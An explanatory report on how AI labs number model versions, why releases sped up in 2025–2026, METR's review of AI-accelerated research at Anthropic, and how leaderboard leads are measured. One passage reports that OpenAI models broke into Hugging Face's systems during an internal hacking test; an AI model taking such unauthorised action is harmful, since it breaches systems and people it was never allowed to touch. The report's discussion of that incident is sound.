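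Semantic versioning works because a software library has a documented interface. Its developers specify what each function accepts and returns, so they know when they have changed it. A language model takes in text and returns text, and that stays the same even when a new version replies very differently. For example, an accounting program might use Heron 3 to extract the total from an invoice and accept only a bare number. If Heron 3.1 adds a sentence of explanation, the program fails. Under semantic versioning, that would be a reason to call the new model Heron 4.

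None of the four labs offers such a guarantee for its models' behaviour. The nearest equivalent is a version identifier for the developer interface, which fixes the format of requests and replies. OpenAI's interface has "v1" in its address, and Anthropic's requires a version date with every request. These identifiers can stay the same through dozens of models.

The size of a decimal step is also a poor guide to how much work went into a version, as Grok 4.7's new base showed. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol "a step function better" than GPT-5.5, which thezvi thought accurate, but raised the number by only 0.1. The size of the improvement depended on the task. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 28 per cent of its long hacking scenarios, only about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Anthropic took 42 days to go up 0.1, from Opus 4.7 to 4.8, and 60 days to go up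 0.5, from Opus 5 to 5.5. If each tenth represented the same amount of progress, Anthropic would have been working three and a half times as fast by September as in May.

### Numbers out of order

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and GPT-4.1 on 14 April, so the higher number belonged to the older model. The numbering makes sense if 4.1 continues the GPT-4o line and 4.5 stands for a larger base model. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time and cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4.1 cost $2 and $8. OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 only to developers, presented it as an improvement on GPT-4o, and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks at a much lower price. On the day of GPT-4.1's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that people were right to make fun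 of the company's model names and proposed fixing them by the summer.

Anthropic once released a new model without changing the version number. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and a better model with the same name on 22 October. The second model scored 49 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, compared with 33 per cent for the first. Only the date in the snapshot's identifier distinguished them. Many users called the second model Claude 3.6, and Anthropic numbered its next Sonnet 3.7.

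Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a reason for such muddles in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said a lab can plan a neat family of model sizes, but some take much longer to train than others, and meanwhile the lab learns how to improve on a size it has already released. He did not think labs could number models like software, going from 3.7 to 3.8, because each new model has different trade-offs, though by mid-2026 Anthropic had gone from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

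Google distinguished successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro by date. It released an experimental version on 25 March 2025, a preview with better coding on 6 May and another preview on 5 June. On 17 June it declared the June preview finished without changing the model. Developers therefore got three different models in 72 days, all called 2.5 Pro. In the summer of 2026 Google released three Flash models in 43 days and gave each its own decimal. The Flash releases were closer together, but counting version numbers exaggerates the difference, because it gives three models in 2026 and only one in 2025. It is harder to compare the size of the changes. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) credits 3.7 Flash with substantial improvements in software engineering and office work after three weeks, but the company had praised its 2025 previews in similar terms.

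The number 3.5 caused a different problem, because Google promised a large model called 3.5 Pro and then did not release it. IT之家 reported that the model appeared in July on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and that one user said it was gone within 30 minutes. Mehta (2026) wrote in *Gemini 3.8 Flash could land any day now* on 2 September that Google had scrapped the model internally, although the company's website still promised it. By 1 October, The News International was treating the cancellation as fact in its news report *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Google apparently assigns a number to a planned family of models before it knows which of them will be good enough to sell.

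Google also kept using the number 3.5 as it released 3.6 and 3.7 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came out on the same day as 3.6 Flash, and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which turns speech into text, came out in August, the same month as 3.7 Flash. In Flash Cyber's case, the old number at least identifies the parent model.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began naming its models by size, as Sol, Terra and Luna, and made the amount of reasoning a separate setting. The GPT-5.5 names, Instant, Thinking and Pro, had roughly indicated how much the model would reason about a question. OpenAI said the new family gave people more choice in how they balance intelligence, speed and cost. Sol kept GPT-5.5's price of $5 and $30, and OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. thezvi compared the scheme to Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku and was content with it.

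Named sizes also mean that the highest-numbered model at OpenAI or Anthropic is not always the best. For seven weeks from 29 September 2026, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-6 Astra, but a developer who picked the highest version number in its list got GPT-6.1 Sol or, from late October, possibly GPT-6.1 Terra.

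## What has sped the release schedule up and what has slowed it

Four companies released new models within three days in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Altman told CNBC that all the companies were iterating faster, and attributed part of the burst to people returning from summer holidays, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's story about "model fatigue". Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that the timing was no coincidence.

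### Launches timed against rivals

A rough calculation supports Abbasi. Together, the seven labs Segreto covers released a model every eight days on average in the first half of 2026. If they released at random at that rate, four launches within three days would happen only about once every five to ten years. But the result depends heavily on the rate. At one launch every five days, it would happen every year or two. Shared holidays and conference dates could also bunch releases, even if no lab was watching its rivals.

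Labs can watch each other, though. Noah Faro, head of technology at the financial AI start-up Farsight, said companies can look at how much cloud computing capacity is free, because they all compete for large blocks of it from a few suppliers. Gossip also travels quickly in the industry.

A similar run took place in late 2025. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. According to The Information and the *Wall Street Journal*, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff at the start of December and told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

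GPT-5.2 came out about ten days after the memo. That is too little time to train and test such a model, so the memo can at most have sped up work that was nearly finished. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week.

Competition therefore explains the clustering of releases better than their increased frequency. Releasing a model two weeks early leaves the average interval between releases unchanged. Competition shortens that interval only if a lab releases models it would otherwise have skipped or saved for a bigger update. Segreto thinks labs did stop saving improvements for an annual flagship, and competition is a plausible reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei defends Anthropic's wish to lead but accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the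 field".

### Customers, computing power and investors

A business that pays for a model by the token can often switch to a rival with little work, so a lab that holds back a better or cheaper model may lose sales every week. Price drove much of the competition in late September 2026. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. According to Last Week in AI, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40 per cent less than Opus 5 and matched the more expensive Fable 5.1 on most work. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. A price war like this adds releases mostly in the cheaper tiers, so it shortens the interval between releases across all tiers more than the interval between flagships.

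Sales also pay for chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. With more chips, a lab can train several versions at once and release them in quick succession. The release record is consistent with this. Anthropic, whose revenue grew faster, had shorter intervals between releases in 2026 than in 2025 by every count except whole-number versions, while OpenAI's total releases did not speed up.

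The evidence that stock listings hurried releases is weaker. In September both companies were preparing to go public, and private investors valued each at nearly $1 trillion. Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 in November, and the company was worth more than $1.27 trillion after its first day of trading, according to *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, an article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. The article argues that "release inflation" has set in and that launches have become a performance target.

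There is no sign that Anthropic rushed Fable 5.2 out before its shares began trading on 19 November. The model came out ten days before trading began, but 69 days after Fable 5.1, which is longer than Anthropic's average gap between flagship releases in 2026. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on 30 November, after Amodei announced a delay to the next model. A share price can move for many reasons in a single day, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

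### The Mollick prediction and the count that tested it

A lab can also use its existing models to build the next ones. On 19 June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, wrote that if AI could improve itself even in a very limited way, he would expect labs to release models and products more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at any other lab.

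A model's weights do not change after release, but labs use their current models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to write software for training and testing the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers do the same with Codex. If these tools get better with each release, the next model should take less time to develop.

There is a limit to how much time this can save, because some of the work is waiting for machines. Suppose a version needs M days of training runs and E days of engineering that cannot overlap with them, and AI makes the engineering s times faster. The new total is

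T = M + E / s

If a release takes 30 days of engineering and 30 days of training runs, making the engineering three times faster cuts the total from 60 days to 40. Faster engineering can't bring the total below 30 days unless the engineers also find ways to shorten the training runs.

A day after Mollick's post, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested his prediction by counting major releases from five labs since the start of 2023.

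| Lab | Releases, early 2023 to mid-2026 | Releases in the last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

By this count, Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. DeepSeek kept a steady pace, and Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025. Google's rate was nearly flat through 2025, then rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026. SwiftAlerts treated that rise as catching up and concluded that, of the five labs, only Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating.

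The counts are too small to support strong conclusions. Google is only one release behind OpenAI over the last year, so reclassifying a single model could put them level. The counting rule is also inconsistent. SwiftAlerts aimed to leave out point releases, but its count of six for Anthropic must include Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, because Fable 5 was the only whole-number Claude model released from July 2025 to mid-June 2026. The chart therefore partly measures how willing each lab was to give small improvements a new number.

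Google's later releases also complicate the result. After the count ended, Google released three more Flash models by early September and four Gemini 4 models by mid-November. Mollick could answer that Google had begun to benefit from its own AI, and Google did credit AI agents with speeding up work on Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the prediction becomes very hard to refute if a lab's release pace is also used to decide whether it has self-improvement.

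Even a perfect count could not establish the cause because, as SwiftAlerts acknowledges, more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same curve. Its article mentions two other possible causes from the same months. Software for running AI on Nvidia's B200 chips became more efficient, and well-known researchers moved to the two leading labs, with Noam Shazeer joining OpenAI and John Jumper leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. These causes reinforce one another, since a lab with more revenue can buy more chips, hire more people and run more AI agents. Separating them requires evidence from inside a lab.

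### Research led by Claude

Anthropic has published figures for the share of its AI research and development that Claude can lead by itself. 新智元 reported that the share rose from below 1 per cent in February 2026 to 12 per cent in May, 22 per cent in July and 26 per cent in August. At OpenAI, AI agents were working 3.1 times as many eight-hour days as the human researchers by mid-August.

Neither figure measures time saved, because an agent may spend days on experiments that nobody would have bothered to run by hand. If Claude instantly finished 26 per cent of the old workload and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole workload would be finished about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Claude's help with work that people lead would raise this speedup, and waiting for training runs would lower it.

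Anthropic had earlier relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's February risk report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

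METR then examined Anthropic much more closely, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR takes no payment for such work, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

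METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

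The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current increase in the pace of progress, perhaps 80 per cent. But it thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances that led to Mythos and reported that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. More computing power for training may also have contributed. So the evidence that AI is the main cause is stronger for the second half of 2026 than for the time when Anthropic's releases first became more frequent.

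Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

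The missing material could strengthen METR's case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, thinks METR is implying that the index is only the part of its argument it is allowed to publish. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.) He also observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with unreleased internal models included.

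Anthropic's public wording had also been more cautious than its private estimate. In an August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and accepted that the real figure might be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of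 progress.

A lab that progresses faster can release models more often or make each release a bigger improvement. Anthropic's flagships came 91 days apart on average in 2025 and 55 days apart in 2026, or about 1.65 times as often. If capabilities improved 1.9 times as fast, the average step from one flagship to the next grew by about 15 per cent. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, it shrank by about 15 per cent. The comparison is rough because the periods do not match exactly and the index includes unreleased models, but it suggests that Anthropic used most of its extra speed to release flagships more often.

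### Late models and halted training

Most of the long gaps in the release record have causes other than a lack of effort. Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro because its candidates were not good enough, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI had already paused work on the first Astra model in August 2026, after tests showed it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported on 8 August that the company was stopping some internal work while it added stricter safeguards.

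Ten days later, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was about to deploy, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Smaller training runs and tests continued. A security incident in July contributed to the decision to pause. During an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers.

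Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag. He suggested that the labs might be trying to keep newcomers out, save money before their stock listings or cope with a shortage of computing capacity. They might also be worried about what their newest models could do.

The lull was short, and the crowded week in September came two weeks after Siegler published his article on 19 August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after it made GPT-5.6 generally available to developers, which matches the median gap between the company's flagship releases since GPT-5. OpenAI might have released Astra earlier without the pause, but the dates show no unusual delay. The suspended larger run could still delay a later model.

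### Government review before release

The US government became a possible source of delay in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

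No count of release intervals includes the 19-day withdrawal, because restoring a model is not a new release. Anthropic's customers still had no access to the company's best model during that time.

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then opened the models to developers generally on 9 July. METR dates its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June, and it usually publishes on the day a model comes out. If the limited release happened that day, the restricted stage lasted 13 days. Without that stage, the general release would have come 64 days after GPT-5.5 instead of 77, which is still longer than OpenAI's average interval.

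If the government reviewed every model for 30 days, each release would come 30 days later, but the gaps between releases would stay the same after the first one, because the lab could build the next model while officials examined the finished one. Reviews slow the pace of releases only if their length varies or if the lab has to stop work and fix something. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't tell how long reviews usually take.

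### Anthropic's pause and the proposed waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it follows people's intentions and values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

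By early December, neither step had lengthened the time between releases. At Anthropic's average pace for 2026, the successor to Fable 5.2 would have been due in early January. The pretraining delay will take longer to affect the schedule, because a new base model needs months of training and testing before customers can use it.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The transfers have no end date, so they could slow later models more than a delay of a few weeks would.

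Amodei's proposed legislation goes further and would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more powerful model before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Unlike a review before release, this wait slows research on the next model, so the delay recurs with each new generation of models.

The cost depends on how much better the new model is at research. During a wait of W days, the lab's researchers keep using the old model. If the new one would have made them g times as fast, the time lost is

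W × (1 − 1/g)

If a new model speeds research up by 10 per cent, a 14-day wait delays research by a little over a day and a 75-day wait by about a week. If the model speeds research up by 50 per cent, the delays are about 5 days and 25 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when progress is about to accelerate sharply, which is when Amodei wants a speed limit.

Critics have said that Anthropic's own steps change little. Amodei called its six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Six weeks may be a real commercial sacrifice for Anthropic and still do little to postpone those capabilities,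 because the company continues its smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals keep training.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the steps. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI, and that Amodei admits a company can set an example without leading. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement.

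Others think the proposed rules would protect the companies already in front. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December (*AI leaders beg*). He has a point about audits and resident evaluators, which would take a larger share of a small lab's budget than of Anthropic's. But if a law required a waiting period only for models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's trial does, it would hold back the leaders while labs behind them could use their new models at once.

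## How a leaderboard lead is measured and how long it lasts

A rule that holds back only the leading models needs a way to identify them, and the best-known rankings often disagree. In the first week of September 2026, voters on the comparison site Arena ranked Claude Fable 5 first. Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on its Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's score for Astra put it at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), two points above Fable 5.1.

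All three rankings can be right, because people's preferences, an average of chosen tests and an estimate of general ability are different things.

### Blind votes on Arena

On Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would come out too high. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a rating R and assumes that

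P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Software then finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a 100-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64 per cent.

The gaps at the top are much smaller than 100 points. IT之家 reported that in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1520. By the formula, people would prefer Carbon to Argon in about 51 of every 100 votes. Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh with 1503, and people would prefer it to Carbon in about 47 of every 100 votes.

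Claude Opus 4.6 also had 1503 points nine months after its release, although Fable 5.2 was then the best model on Artificial Analysis' tests. Perhaps most visitors ask questions that both models answer well, so votes depend more on style than on ability. IT之家 warns that the ranking reflects users' preferences, not absolute ability.

Arena also corrects its scores for voter bias. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that people casting these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation so that neither affects a model's score.

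New models need time to collect votes. Arena added Argon to its text ranking on the day of its release, but it added GPT-6 Astra on 11 September, eight days after release, and GPT-5.6 Sol 22 days after general release. Astra was missing when Fable 5 led in early September. Fable 5.1 was already ranked, with 1504 points to Fable 5's 1507, according to IT之家. Fable 5's rating had a margin of error of 5 points, so the 3-point gap was too small to tell which model people preferred.

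### A weighted average of nine tests

The Intelligence Index is simpler to calculate. If a model scores sᵢ on test i, and that test has weight wᵢ, the index is

I = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

where the weights add up to 1. The choice of tests and weights is a judgement about what matters. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, which gives a quarter of the weight to each of four fields.

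| Field | Test | Weight | Best model in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
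| Science | CritPt v2 | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 led overall with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Slightly different weights could have reversed them. Opus scored 68 per cent on HLE-Diamond, a broad exam of reasoning and knowledge, and 61 per cent on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Astra scored 64 and 72. If Artificial Analysis had dropped HLE-Diamond and given its weight to CritPt, Opus would have lost 0.7 points and Astra would have gained 0.8, which would probably have put Astra first. (Astra's CritPt score comes from a lower effort setting than its overall score, so the calculation is approximate.)

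A new version of the index can also change the order when no lab has released anything. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 points on 3 September, five fewer than Fable 5.1. The next day the firm removed a science test that the best models had saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. The firm had held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches, but decided the frontier was moving too quickly to wait for version 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By late October Astra had 57 points and was second, while Fable 5.1 was no longer in the top three.

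First place also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. Opus 5.5 scored only 35 at its lowest effort setting, which cost about a tenth as much per task. Fable 5.2 later led with 65 points, but each task cost $26.54 and took about 44 minutes on average, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It was the most expensive of the 73 models with a listed cost. GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 55 for $1.27 a task.

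### One scale for many benchmarks

The ECI has to compare models that took different benchmarks. Epoch AI borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. In the current version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

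Here θ is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI score, and b is the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope, a, controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The sigmoid function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. On a benchmark of right-or-wrong questions, this value is the chance that the model answers a typical question correctly. When θ equals b, that chance is 50 per cent.

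Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model's expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent as its ECI goes from 140 to 150. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25 to 72 per cent. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well in that range, but not at the frontier of September 2026, where the expected scores would be 98.0 per cent for Fable 5.1 (ECI 164) and 98.7 per cent for Astra (ECI 166). On an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 165, their expected scores would be about 45 and 55 per cent.

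Software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores and not the models' release dates or developers. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Because every new result can affect the whole calculation, a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

Labs report some of the scores themselves and may choose results that flatter their models. Epoch AI says in *Epoch Capabilities Index* that it reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. The index leaves out Arena-style ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

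Astra led overall in September, but its lead also depended on the kind of task. It scored a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### From 352 days to about seven weeks

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. The next-longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The mean is almost the same, at 49 days. GPT-5.5 Pro, the seventeenth model, took the lead 784 days after Claude 3 Opus did, and 16 leads were completed in that time.

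The exact length of a lead depends on which dates are used. Epoch AI ends GPT-4's lead on 29 February 2024, but Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March, so customers had no better model than GPT-4 by this measure for 356 days. The 98-day figure for o1's lead becomes 104 days with the date in another Epoch AI table, which lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that overtook o1, six days later.

The Decoder took the shorter leads as a sign of much fiercer competition. There are more strong rivals now than GPT-4 had in 2023, but most of the recent changes at the top of the ECI were OpenAI models replacing other OpenAI models. The table continues the sequence into September 2026, using Lee's rounded scores for the last three models.

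| Leading model | ECI score | First place from | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 Aug 2025 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | 7 Oct 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 11 Dec 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 155.9 | 5 Feb 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 5 Mar 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 23 Apr 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 9 Jul 2026 | 54 |
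| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 1 Sep 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 3 Sep 2026 | at most 67 |

Astra's lead ended by 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two models held the top two places on the ECI by late November. Hong also tested both on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

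If nothing else overtook Astra first, these ten leads lasted 46 days on average, hardly shorter than those since early 2024. But a single company, OpenAI, held first place for 434 of the 459 days, compared with 23 for Google and 2 for Anthropic. Fable 5.1's two-day lead could be seen only in hindsight, because testers need time to run the benchmarks.

On 23 July 2026, during OpenAI's long lead on the ECI, the top five models on Arena were four from Anthropic and one from Meta, according to a list by the bank MUFG (2026). Fable 5 was first that day and still first in the week ending 6 September, 45 days later.

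A widely repeated figure for the average lead on Arena is 35 days. It comes from a short post by Peter Smith on the news site Aigazine. Smith credits lmarena.ai, Arena's former web address, with an analysis of every leader since mid-2023, and also writes that most former leaders drop out of the top five within five months. Smith doesn't link to the analysis, list the leaders or give a rule for ties.

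The 35-day figure would require about 26 leaders between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, which is plausible because Arena often ranks versions of the same model separately. MUFG's list for July 2025, for example, puts Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of it in the top two places. Without the original list, nobody can tell how many of the changes were between companies or larger than the margin of error. Epoch AI's seven-week figure is better supported because Epoch publishes the dates and scores behind it.

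The Intelligence Index changed leaders quickly that autumn. Opus 5.5 was first when version 5 appeared on 27 October. The next day, Artificial Analysis announced Gemini 4 Carbon as the new leader, although only selected users had access to it. Fable 5.2 came out 12 days later and took first place, which it still held in early December. GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place on 17 November, ahead of Carbon (60 points) and Opus 5.5 (59 points), according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

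In late November, Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index and Carbon led Arena. GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx, a new benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first even though they found it bad at software engineering. By citing different rankings, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could all advertise the best model in the world in the same week.

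### Why more releases shorten a lead

Suppose k labs each release a model every T days, and a share p of all releases takes first place. Together the labs make k/T releases a day, so the lead changes kp/T times a day. The average lead therefore lasts

T / (kp)

If four labs each release a model every 60 days and p is 0.3, the average lead lasts 60 / (4 × 0.3) = 50 days, close to what Epoch AI found. This holds even if releases are unevenly spaced, so timing launches against rivals changes the average only if it changes p.

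If every lab releases twice as often and p stays at 0.3, the average lead falls to 25 days. This can happen without AI improving any faster, since the labs may be dividing the same progress into smaller steps.

In practice p would probably fall too, because a smaller step is less likely to carry a trailing lab past the leader. Suppose two labs improve at the same steady rate, with one always 30 days behind the other. If both release every 60 days, the leading lab takes first place with every release. The trailing lab takes it only when its rival's latest model is more than 30 days old, which is true half the time if the two schedules are unrelated. First place therefore changes 1.5 times every 60 days, for an average lead of 40 days. If both labs release every 30 days, the trailing lab never takes first place, but the leading lab replaces its own model every 30 days, so each lead lasts 30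 days. Doubling the release rate has shortened the average lead by a quarter, even though the two labs no longer trade first place.

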